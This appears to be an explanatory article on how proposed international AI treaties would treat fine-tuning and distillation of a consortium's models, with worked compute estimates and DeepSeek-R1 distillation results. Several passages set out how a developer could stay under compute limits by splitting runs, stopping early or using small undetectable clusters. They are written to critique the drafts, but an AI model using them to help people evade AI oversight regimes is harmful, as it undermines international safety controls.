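# Distillation and fine-tuning of an international AI consortium's models by outside developers

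## The question: who may build on the consortium's models

Several AI governance proposals would have governments set up a single international body, or consortium, with the sole right to develop the most advanced AI. Everyone else would have to stop at an agreed limit. The AI development that only the consortium may carry out is called the reserved frontier, and any company, state, university or person building AI outside the consortium is called an outside developer. No such consortium exists yet, so questions about its rules are questions about what those rules should be.

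An outside developer who gathers tens of thousands of chips and trains a rival to the consortium's best model plainly breaks the rule. Cases that start from the consortium's own models are harder to judge. A developer might download a model the consortium has published and train it further (fine-tuning), or put millions of questions to a consortium model and train a smaller model on the answers (distillation). Either can cost a tiny fraction of what the original model cost. Whether either falls within the reserved frontier depends on exactly what the consortium has reserved, which can sensibly be defined in more than one way.

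### Why a monopoly, and why share

Two arguments for exclusivity concern timing and competition. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a worldwide moratorium on advanced AI development outside a single, heavily guarded facility. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the work people do.) They thought the usual alternative, auditing systems after companies have built them, would come too late because a powerful system might improve quickly during training. Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, put more weight on competition. He argued that a lone project could study how to control powerful systems without getting caught in a race, and that the cap on everyone else's training would not affect the vast majority of AI work.

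*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from the research organisation Forethought, argues more modestly that even a short monopoly would leave room to slow down for a few months at a time if AI began to speed up its own development. It adds that a monopoly would make theft of the models easier to prevent. The note also states that a centralised project could concentrate power and reduce innovation compared with private development under regulation. These drawbacks are a reason to keep the reserved frontier no wider than necessary, which is partly why its exact boundary matters.

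A consortium that shared nothing would struggle to win support from the countries it asks to stop their own advanced AI development. Hausenloy and colleagues would distribute the benefits among all member states, beginning with scientific results, since sharing a result with one more country costs almost nothing. Forethought wants countries outside the project to benefit too, so that they have less reason to steal models, spy or race. Its preferred precedent is Intelsat, the international organisation that set up and owned a global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* treats Intelsat as proof that several countries can jointly build a technology with commercial and strategic value. One participant in the online discussion of the paper added that some spread of the technology might also be good because it keeps power from concentrating.

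The consortium could share a model by selling access to it. Customers would send questions to a model running on the consortium's machines and receive answers, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The consortium could log the traffic, refuse customers and shut the service down. Another way to share the model is to publish it for download. A hospital that may not send patient records to anyone else's server could then run the model on its own machines and modify it, and the consortium could not shut that copy down.

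### Weights, computation and derived models

In that second case, a developer downloads a file of weights. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Released weights are those the owner has published for others to download. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that the file for one of today's leading models is several terabytes. She said a thief who obtained it would have the model's capabilities without needing the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into developing them.

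Training means showing the model text and adjusting the weights so that its predictions improve. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Engineers count the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication, and they estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training computation in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*ScAn-Bench* (2026), a paper on how researchers study the effects of scale, explains the 6. Producing a prediction takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for every token. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much, so another 4. *UberWeb* (2026) applies the rule to a list of open models. Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model with 8 billion parameters, went through 36 trillion tokens, so its training took 6 × 8×10^9 × 3.6×10^13, or about 1.7×10^24 FLOP. (10^24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros.)

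When someone applies the rule to a modified model that uses only some of its weights for each token, only those active weights count. If a developer trains on the same examples several times, every pass counts. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) multiplies the total length of the examples by the number of passes.

The result is rough. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared such estimates with hardware-based ones, which multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed the chips reached. Across 23 cases, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. A difference of that size is tolerable if legal limits are set at powers of ten, but less so for a developer just under a limit.

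Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model's weights on new data. It is part of post-training, which covers all training after a model's first large run, including reinforcement learning (training by reward for good results). Fine-tuning often takes little compute compared with the first run. Erben and colleagues estimated that Meta used about 3.5×10^23 FLOP to fine-tune its largest Llama 3 model, around 1 per cent of the first run. But the definition sets no limit on compute, and they put the post-training share for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at roughly 20 per cent.

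In distillation, the developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Toner traces the technique to Google researchers who developed it in 2015 for image and speech recognition. With language models, it now mostly means training the student on the teacher's written answers. She stresses that the practice is ordinary. Google distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions, and academics distil commercial models all the time. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes distillation as a way to get a capable model without the massive cost of training from scratch. The developer needs only the teacher's answers, not its weights, so API access is enough.

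A derived model is a model made by altering another model's weights or by training on its outputs.

### Why derived models are a hard case

A ban on large training runs rests on the assumption that nobody can build a dangerous model without one. If that is true, inspectors can find everyone who tries by watching for large runs, which are fairly easy to detect. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) put the hardware for training a frontier model at 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips on which most AI runs, whereas running the finished model takes only a few.

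The assumption already weakens over time, because better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability. Barnett found estimates of this reduction ranging from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year. Hausenloy and colleagues anticipated this and propose that the consortium lower its limit as methods improve.

Derived models are a different problem, and lowering the limit may not solve it, because they inherit capability from somebody else's training run. If the consortium uses 10^26 FLOP to train a model and publishes the weights, the next developer starts from that model, and the size of that developer's own run is a poor guide to the capability of the result. Something similar holds for distillation. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters went from under 1 per cent to more than 50 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems after training on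 reasoning written by commercial frontier models, though it stayed below 17 per cent on a harder set.

The extent of this inheritance is disputed. Toner told the senators that nobody can use distillation to steal a model wholesale. She said it lets a developer speed up or skip certain phases of training, but the developer must still do the rest. If she is right, training a student that rivals its teacher requires a good deal besides the teacher's answers, and some of that may be large enough for inspectors to see.

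Fine-tuning raises a separate worry because nobody can recall released weights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) concludes that governments cannot stop people from using the open models already in circulation but can stop large modifications to them. That is reasonable, since a large modification needs a lot of chips, but it leaves open what to do about small modifications with important effects.

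Some rule for outside developers seems necessary even if the consortium is careful about what it releases. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if somebody could modify it into a dangerous one, even when it is harmless as it stands. By that standard, the consortium alone would be responsible for releasing only weights that stay safe however they are modified, and it would hardly matter who fine-tunes them. But the consortium would have to foresee every modification, including ones that use methods nobody has invented yet. A very cautious consortium might release almost nothing, and members would lose much of the benefit that persuaded them to join.

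### Four ways to draw the line

The simplest rule is a compute test, which sets a threshold for how much computation a training run uses. Erben and colleagues explain that it appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate the figure before training begins and outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets. The figure also rises with cost, so the burden falls on those with the most money. The test's weakness, as noted above, is that post-training and training data written by other models can add a great deal of ability with little computation.

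An origin test classifies a model by the model it was made from. A developer who starts from a consortium model has made a derived model, whether the extra training took an afternoon or a year. But origin is a poor guide to danger, since a version retrained to sort invoices and one retrained to break into computers both count as derived. Someone also has to prove the origin, which is difficult with distillation because the student model need not contain any of the teacher's weights.

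A capability test sets the limit by what the finished model can do. This comes closest to the consortium's purpose, and Scher and colleagues say they would prefer it. They settled for computation as the measure because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before it is trained. A regulator can test the model afterwards, but by then a forbidden model would already exist, and Barnett regards proving that a developer has deleted every copy as an unsolved problem. Miotti doubts the tests themselves, arguing that no one has a complete list of dangerous abilities to test for.

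The remaining test is permission, meaning whether the source model's owner allowed the use. Courts already know how to read licences and contracts, and the owner can set different terms for different customers. According to Toner, when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic found Chinese firms distilling their models to build competitors, they treated it as a breach of their terms of service. Distillation by an academic with no rival product is widely seen as legitimate. Permission doesn't show whether a use is safe, because an owner may allow something dangerous by mistake or forbid something harmless to protect its sales.

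A treaty can combine a capability limit with a compute limit. Hausenloy and colleagues reserve for the consortium both research beyond a certain capability level and training beyond a certain amount of computation, as if the two went together. They roughly do for models trained from scratch, but a derived model can cross one limit without crossing the other, and then it matters a lot which limit the drafters meant.

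### Three outside developers

Suppose the consortium exists and offers two models, S and R. S is its frontier system, and customers can buy access to it, but the consortium has not released its weights. R took 3×10^26 FLOP to train, and the consortium has published its weights.

Developer A fine-tunes R on hospital records with 10^21 FLOP.

Developer B also starts from R's weights but continues training at large scale, using 1.2×10^26 FLOP. B wants to improve the model's general ability rather than specialize it for a particular trade.

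Developer C leaves R alone. C buys access to S, collects 2 million answers and uses them to train an existing open model with 32 billion parameters. The answers average 8,000 tokens, since S writes out its reasoning at length, which makes 1.6×10^10 tokens in all. C goes through them three times. By the rule of thumb:

6 × 3.2×10^10 parameters × 1.6×10^10 tokens × 3 passes ≈ 9.2×10^21 FLOP

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP. The last column of the table applies that speed to each developer, but only as a rough guide, since a model like R might not fit in the memory of 16 chips during training.

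| Developer | Starting point | Own training, in FLOP | Share of R's training | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | R's weights | 10^21 | 1/300,000 | about 18 hours |
| B | R's weights | 1.2×10^26 | 2/5 | about 240 years |
| C | An open model, plus answers from S | 9.2×10^21 | about 1/33,000 | just under 7 days |

B could not do this quietly, because it would need around 14,000 H100s to finish in 100 days at the same efficiency. A and C could each do it with equipment that fits in a small server room, if the memory problem can be solved.

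The FLOP column counts only the computation each developer used. If a regulator adds the training of the model each one started from, A comes to just over 3×10^26 FLOP and B to 4.2×10^26, and the 120,000-to-1 gap between them shrinks to 1.4 to 1. C's total is less certain. If C's open model was trained on 36 trillion tokens, as Qwen3-8B was, its original training took about 6.9×10^24 FLOP, some 750 times what C added. The total could also include the computation that went into S, which produced C's 2 million answers. Erben and colleagues would generally exclude the computation behind model-written training data, partly because an auditor can hardly tell whether a dataset contains such text, let alone which model wrote it.

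## Three draft treaties and what they leave to outsiders

Three proposals describe what a treaty creating a consortium might contain. Hausenloy and colleagues describe a body called MAGIC and the ban that would protect its monopoly. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of its working note, ends with a plain-English treaty for an organisation nicknamed "Intelsat for AGI". Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the longest text, which has full articles with definitions and a commentary.

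Scher and colleagues' agreement forbids frontier development to everyone, including the governments in charge of it, and does not set up a consortium. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the agreement has fifteen articles, the first of which bars signatories from developing artificial superintelligence and from letting anyone in their jurisdiction work towards it. A technical body would inspect and approve other people's training but would have no frontier project. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored development project only as something that might have to exist before governments lift the ban. The agreement matters here because it has by far the most explicit rules on training that starts from an existing model, and a consortium could copy them.

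### What outsiders may not build

Under MAGIC's monopoly, outsiders could not take research "beyond a defined capability level" or carry out training runs above a compute limit. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10^24 FLOP, based on the frontier models of 2023, which member countries would enforce by ordering cloud-computing companies to block larger runs. They don't define the capability level or say who would measure it. They knew about this gap, since they leave the detailed rules for enforcing the ban outside the paper's scope.

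Suppose a developer takes R and pushes it past the capability level with a short training run. The developer has broken the capability rule but stayed well within the compute limit. A court would have to decide whether the capability rule was a prohibition in its own right or only described the purpose of the compute limit.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), a companion text by a MAGIC co-author, avoids this problem by making the two tests separate obligations. One paragraph requires states to prohibit AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. Another requires them to prohibit human-level AI, AGI and superintelligence, and mentions no amount of computation. A small derived model that reached human level across a wide range of tasks would therefore be illegal, however little computation its developer used.

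Forethought sets its limit a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP, and lets the project adjust it later. A member country may exceed the limit if the project approves and inspectors can verify that the new model is not gaining a meaningful ability to automate AI research. A model's capabilities matter only when a member asks to exceed the limit. The treaty text is therefore looser than the note's own summary, in which members ban all frontier training outside the project.

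Training R took 3×10^26 FLOP, which is below this limit. An outside developer could train a model of R's size from scratch without consulting anyone, so it would be odd to treat fine-tuning R as entering the reserved frontier.

Scher and colleagues chose the same limit as MAGIC, 10^24, in 2025. By then it was slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3×10^24. They wanted a margin because methods are improving and nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model.

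### When the consortium may release weights

Only Forethought gives a procedure for releasing weights. It is a major decision, which needs two thirds of the votes, and votes follow ownership shares. The United States would hold 52 per cent, the eight other founding members 15 per cent between them, and all countries in good standing 10 per cent, with the remaining 23 per cent for sale to later members. The United States could therefore block any release. If every share carried a vote, it could win one with the support of all the other founders, since together they would have 67 per cent. (Companies may buy shares but get no votes, which would shift these figures a little.)

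Countries outside the project that are in good standing may pay for API access to the models the project has decided to make available, but no outside country receives the weights. A country is in good standing if it has verifiably not tried to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP without permission and has not attacked member countries, by cyber attack or otherwise.

The preamble sets a harder condition by committing the project to building AGI that is safe, secure and beneficial. A safe model has passed extensive tests meant to minimise the risk of losing control of it, and it cannot help anyone carry out a catastrophic plan such as making a new bioweapon. A secure model is one that nobody can steal, even with the resources of a state, and that "cannot realistically be altered into models that are not safe".

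The project can meet the condition for S by guarding the file. Forethought would encrypt the weights and give each founding member a part of them. This doesn't help with R, because anyone can download it. R would have to stay safe even when people try to make it unsafe, so whether it meets the condition depends on which alterations count as realistic.

On one reading, every lawful alteration counts. The same treaty lets outsiders use up to 10^27 FLOP without approval, more than three times what R's own training took. R would therefore have to withstand B's training run and runs eight times larger. A capable general-purpose model seems unlikely to pass that test, so the project would probably release nothing of much use.

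That seems too strict. Withholding R would do little to stop somebody with a budget near 10^27 FLOP, who could train a larger model from scratch. It would matter much more for somebody with 16 chips for a weekend, who could alter R but never train anything like it. The voters could better ask how much easier R would make it to obtain a dangerous model. Testers could then concentrate on alterations that need little compute, about the size of A or C. Forethought does not draw this distinction, though it acknowledges in the note that many of the specifics must be wrong.

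The project might also give R's weights to a few named hospitals instead of publishing them. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop further spread if only a limited group had the weights. It would still be extremely difficult to verify that nobody in the group had made another copy. A would lose nothing, while B would have to explain why it wanted the weights.

None of this concerns C, because C does not alter S. Answering 2 million questions leaves S unchanged, and the model C alters is an open one that somebody else made.

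### Whose computation counts

A compute limit can apply to the new training run alone or to all the training behind the finished model. Hausenloy and colleagues measure "total computation used for an AI model's training run", which could mean either. Their method of enforcement suggests they mean the new run alone, because a cloud company can see training on its own machines but has no record of a model's earlier training. Miotti's treaty seems to count all the training, because it limits the computation required to develop the system. It bans the transfer, possession and use of systems over the limit, as well as their development. R is 300 times over that limit, so A would break the treaty by downloading R, before training anything.

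Scher and colleagues are much more careful about definitions. In their agreement a training run is any process that adjusts a model's parameters by gradient-based or other search methods, and they name fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as examples. Post-training has its usual meaning but also includes any training at all on a model that existed before the agreement took effect. They then set these limits:

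- above 10^22 FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance and get approval;
- above 10^23 FLOP, post-training is banned;
- above 10^24 FLOP, all training is banned.

The agreement does not count the original model's training toward the new run's total. The lower limit for post-training partly makes up for this. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with open weights. With a single limit, a developer could take one of these and add almost another 10^24 FLOP of training. The separate limit cuts that allowance to a tenth. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that the rule is meant for models that predate the agreement, but the definition seems to include later ones too.

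This makes the compute limit depend partly on a model's origin. The limit is lower for a developer who starts from existing weights, but not for one who only trains on another model's answers. If C trained a student from scratch entirely on text from S, that would be a first training run, and the ban would begin at 10^24. Because C starts from an existing open model, the ban begins at 10^23, although S's answers might contribute as much to the result either way.

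Most other proposals have no rule for post-training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, chosen for their detailed enforcement or verification measures. MAGIC and the Forethought treaty are not among them. Four concentrate on verification and set no limits. The other four would ban training above 10^24, 10^25 or, in two cases, 10^27 FLOP. Only the agreement by Scher and colleagues has a numerical limit for post-training.

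A 2025 plan by Miotti and several co-authors, one of the proposals with a ban at 10^27, would instead require a licence for modifications of any size that increase a model's capability. That criterion is close to the real concern about derived models. It probably covers C, who is modifying an open model to make it more capable. Whether it covers A is less clear, since training on hospital records makes R better at hospital work and perhaps at nothing else. A regulator could easily approve A's application, but the rule relies on developers to apply.

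### The three developers under each limit

The table counts only each developer's own training run.

| Draft | Limit | A: 10^21 | B: 1.2×10^26 | C: 9.2×10^21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Ban above 10^24 | Allowed | Banned, 120 times over | Allowed, under 1% of the limit |
| Forethought | Approval needed above 10^27 | Allowed | Allowed, 12% of the limit | Allowed |
| Scher and colleagues | Approval needed above 10^22; post-training banned above 10^23 | Allowed | Banned, 1,200 times over | Allowed, 8% below the approval limit |

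B breaks two of the three limits, and C breaks none.

On the totals worked out earlier, counting the original model's training as well puts all three developers, including the hospital project, over MAGIC's limit but leaves them under Forethought's. This is not much better, since neither way of counting lets a regulator stop C and leave A alone. If the regulator also counted the teacher's computation, as some proposals would, C could pass even 10^27, provided S was large enough.

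C's run is only 8 per cent below the threshold at which the agreement by Scher and colleagues requires approval. A fourth pass through the data would take it over, to 1.2×10^22 FLOP. The two usual ways of estimating training computation differ by more than 8 per cent, so C and an inspector could disagree in good faith about whether C had crossed the threshold. Switching to less precise arithmetic would not help C, because the agreement counts either the operations performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. C could stay clearly below the threshold by stopping after two passes. It might also avoid the threshold by splitting the work into several smaller runs, since the limits apply to each run and the agreement has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model.

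B would face severe penalties under this agreement, which presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. Other countries could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes on the hardware. Penalties like these are a good reason to word the ban so that it clearly excludes ordinary fine-tuning.

A needs no approval for the run but might not be free to choose its machines. The agreement requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, or more than their combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory, to be in a declared, monitored facility. If R needs more memory than that during training, the hospital project has to move to a monitored data centre, even though its run is only a tenth of the size that requires approval.

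### Other clauses that might reach C

If C does make the fourth pass, it must now hand over its training code, all its training data and an estimate of the computation before it starts. Inspectors from both the United States and China have to approve the run in writing, at the facility, and either side can refuse. The inspectors would see the 2 million answers but might not recognise them as S's work. They can ask for further documents, and they would have grounds to refuse the run if C didn't give them sufficient access to the data.

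Above 10^22 FLOP, developers may use only methods on an approved list, which the technical body maintains. Scher and colleagues include "data generation" in their definition of the methods used to create frontier models, along with model designs and training algorithms. The technical body could therefore leave distillation from frontier models off the list, which would make any run above 10^22 FLOP that relied on it illegal. This is the closest any of the three drafts comes to banning distillation, but it only gives the technical body the power to do so, as the draft does not say which methods would be on the list.

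Under Article XIII, the technical body may also test models. Testing suits distillation better than counting operations does, because a test shows what the student can do regardless of how it learned. According to the commentary, reviewers could look for dangerous abilities and check whether the training data was meant to teach something like automating AI research. But the article covers only models from declared training, so nobody tests C's three-pass model, which is never declared.

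Article VIII, on research, has no minimum size. It restricts improvements in training methods that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically cut the computation needed to develop it. Inventing a much better way to distil models would fall under this. Using a well-known way, as C does, probably would not, because it improves only a model and the article is about improving methods. Somebody could still argue that C does what the article is meant to prevent, which is getting a capable general model for very little computation. That argument would not have much force unless the technical body widened its definition of restricted research, which it has the power to do. The article does not restrict A, since it permits and encourages research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis.

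MAGIC's capability rule would apply to C if the student passed whatever capability level was eventually defined. Hausenloy and colleagues also propose a rule on sharing research that bears indirectly on distillation. MAGIC might try to make AI safer by finding ways to get the same ability from smaller opaque models. They warn that if these techniques became public, others could use them to make the largest models far more capable. So they want MAGIC to vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from member countries. The same reasoning applies to S's answers, which also help outsiders get more ability from less training. But a rule for vetting research would not cover a customer who collects answers one at a time, unless the consortium treats selling access as a form of sharing.

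Forethought's treaty offers more here, because C needs access to S and the project controls that access. The project chooses which models to open up and owns the intellectual property in its work, including the resulting models. It could presumably require anyone who wants access to promise not to distil S. Members must also keep to any other agreements the project makes, which could include a rule against distillation.

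If C's country is not a member, the only remaining sanction applies to the whole country. Distillation is not one of the grounds for losing good standing, but the members decide each country's standing by a two-thirds vote, and they might decide that letting C carry on was a form of aggression. The country would then lose its API access, its share of the profits and all AI-related trade because of something one company did with 16 chips. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar option, barring countries outside the agreement from using AI models through APIs. That would stop C if it were in such a country, but it would not stop an identical company in a member state.

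### Lowering the limit

The drafters could also try to cover C by lowering the compute limit, which they all expect to adjust. Miotti's treaty requires the parties to review the limit at least once a year. Under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can change the limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both accept it. Cutting the approval limit from 10^22 to 5×10^21 FLOP would cover C but not A.

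That works only because C's run happens to be nine times the size of A's. A hospital group with twenty times as many records would need a larger run than C's. If the consortium lowered a 10^24 limit as methods improved, at the slowest rate Barnett reports (a factor of 3 a year), the limit would fall to the size of C's run in a little over four years and to the size of A's about two years later. At the fastest rate, a factor of 60 a year, it would fall to the size of C's run in about fourteen months.

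Finding the offenders would be harder than changing the number. Koopmanschap and Barten studied how well inspectors could detect hidden computing facilities of different sizes. Satellites reliably detect sites with about 10,000 H100s or more, mainly because of their cooling equipment. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive features visible from outside. Sales records help, but of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in their figures, between hundreds of thousands and several million have no known owner.

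B, with its 14,000 H100s, is just large enough to be detected if it makes no effort to hide. C is too small, since it needs only 16 H100s for a week. The ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP has the same weakness, because 16 H100s, the most anyone may keep outside a monitored facility, would reach that limit in 73 days. The consortium would be more likely to notice C in its own records, which would show that one customer had asked S for 16 billion tokens of text.

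## DeepSeek-R1's small models: what distillation transfers

After its week of training, C has a 32-billion-parameter model trained on three passes through 16 billion tokens of S's output. How much the consortium should worry depends on how much of S's ability that model acquired. The best-documented case of such transfer is a family of six small models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Experiments from before and after that release help explain why those models turned out so well and where the same method works less well.

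### Two ways to learn from a teacher

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token from them. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a student to reproduce the teacher's whole set of probabilities as well as the correct answer. They worked with images and speech, where the options are labels, but the formula is the same for tokens. It has an adjustable setting, the temperature T:

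p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of option i and p_i is its probability. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher's scores are 5 for "Canberra", 3 for "Sydney" and 0 for "bread". At the usual temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 88, 12 and 0.6 per cent. At a temperature of 2, they are about 69, 25 and 6 per cent. A higher temperature gives the unlikely options more weight, so the student learns that "Sydney" is a much more plausible mistake than "bread".

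Training then reduces a quantity called the loss, which measures how far the student is from its target. For language models, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a study from Apple, use this loss at each position in the text:

loss = −T² × Σ_i (teacher's p_i) × log(student's p_i)

The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Raising the temperature T weakens the loss's effect on the student's weights by a factor of about T². Multiplying the loss by T² corrects for this, so that other training goals, such as getting the right answer, don't start to dominate.

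The probabilities carry a surprising amount of information. In a test on handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues found that a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. It still learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave for images of other digits. Once they had corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test.

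The other form of distillation uses only what the teacher writes. The student goes through a question and the teacher's answer, and training raises the probability it gives to each token of that answer. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on web-browsing agents, writes the loss for an answer of n tokens as:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ_i log(student's probability for token i, given everything before it)

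This is the earlier formula with the temperature set to 1 and a probability of 1 assigned to whatever the teacher wrote. A student trained on the answer "Canberra" learns nothing about the probability the teacher gave to "Sydney", unless the developer asks the same question many times and "Sydney" appears in about one answer in eight.

C has to use written answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) point out in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that a commercial API hides both the model and its next-token probabilities. Some services show the scores of the few top-ranked tokens, but the first loss sums over a vocabulary that both models share, and C's open model may well split text into different tokens than S does.

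Having only the text puts C at less of a disadvantage than one might expect. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried three ways of extracting a maths model's ability. Matching its top-ranked scores recovered 12 per cent of the ability, matching all its scores recovered 56 per cent, and training on text it had generated recovered 96 per cent. The comparison is a little uneven, because the score-matching students were apparently trained on the prompts alone, without full solutions. Still, a consortium that hid S's probabilities but sold its text would not protect S very much.

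Hiding S's reasoning would do more. The small model in *The Distillation Game* scored above 50 per cent on school maths after training on frontier models' written reasoning, but only 3.4 per cent after training on questions and final answers alone. Training on summaries of the reasoning gave results in between. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that AI companies do withhold their models' reasoning from customers or show them only a summary. Students also learn less from concise reasoning, according to *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026). Of two teachers with nearly identical accuracy, the more concise one produced a student that scored 56.9 per cent, compared with 59.0 per cent for the other's student. C's budget of 8,000 tokens per answer assumes that S shows its reasoning.

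### Six students of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 also writes out its working at length before it answers. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1* how the company made it from a base model with 671 billion parameters, largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempted problems in maths, programming, science and logic, and the training rewarded attempts that ended in the right answer. For an early version trained only this way, the score on AIME, a maths competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

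To make training data for the small models, the team had a partly trained R1 attempt each problem several times and kept only the correct, readable attempts, which gave about 600,000 samples. Roughly 200,000 more cover writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks, and some of these come from an older DeepSeek model's training data. The full set has 804,745 samples, three quarters of them maths or code, and averages 5,355 tokens per sample, or 4.3 billion in total. Producing the data took about 5,000 GPU-hours, which the team priced at $10,000.

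DeepSeek then trained six open models on these samples, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, making two or three passes over the data for each. The team expected reinforcement learning to improve these models substantially, but left it out to show what distillation could do alone.

By the rule of thumb, training the 32-billion-parameter student took between 1.7×10^21 and 2.5×10^21 FLOP. That is one to two days on 16 H100s, and roughly a fifth to a quarter of C's run. All six students together took at most about 10^22 FLOP, which is the threshold at which Scher and colleagues' agreement would start to require approval for a single run.

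The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in one attempt. AIME and MATH-500 test competition maths, GPQA Diamond tests doctoral-level science, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
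| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The 32-billion-parameter student reached about 91 per cent of its teacher's score on AIME and 87 per cent on the science and programming tests, with a twentieth of the parameters. Even the smallest student beat GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on both maths tests. It did much worse than GPT-4o on science questions and programming, which suggests that the maths training had not improved its general ability.

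DeepSeek also trained its own 671-billion-parameter base model on the same samples as one stage in making R1. Right after that stage, the large model scored 78.1 on AIME, 71.2 on GPQA Diamond and 64.6 on LiveCodeBench. The training text was the same, so most of the gap between the 32-billion-parameter student and R1 probably comes from the models they started from. If that is right, C could collect more of S's answers and still not close such a gap.

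The last row of the table shows the results for the 32-billion-parameter base model trained without a teacher. DeepSeek gave it more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, each with 512 attempts at problems, for a total of over 5 million attempts. It scored nearly 26 points lower than the distilled version on AIME and 17 points lower on LiveCodeBench. The distilled model didn't need a long search for good ways of reasoning, because R1 had already done it.

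Guo and colleagues conclude that distilling a strong model into a small one works very well, while a small model that relies on large-scale reinforcement learning needs enormous computing power and may still do worse. But they think that going beyond the boundaries of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. This is moderately reassuring for the consortium, because it suggests that outsiders could follow the frontier cheaply but would need large training runs to get ahead of it.

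The paper also reports that some of the web pages used to train DeepSeek's base model contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. The team did not include these answers deliberately, but acknowledges that the base model may have picked up some knowledge from those models indirectly. If S became popular, its answers would also spread across the web, and nearly every later model would train on some of them. Any test for distillation based on a model's origin would therefore need to set a minimum amount of S's output, or require that the developer collected it deliberately.

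### Why imitation failed in 2023

Less than two years before R1, distillation from a commercial model looked like a dead end. Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of conversation with ChatGPT, much of which users had posted online. The results seemed excellent at first. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

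On tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, however, where answers are right or wrong, the imitation models did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. Training on more data of the same kind didn't help. The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy layout, and raters without expert knowledge often missed their errors. A consortium that judged C's student by how it comes across in conversation could make the same mistake.

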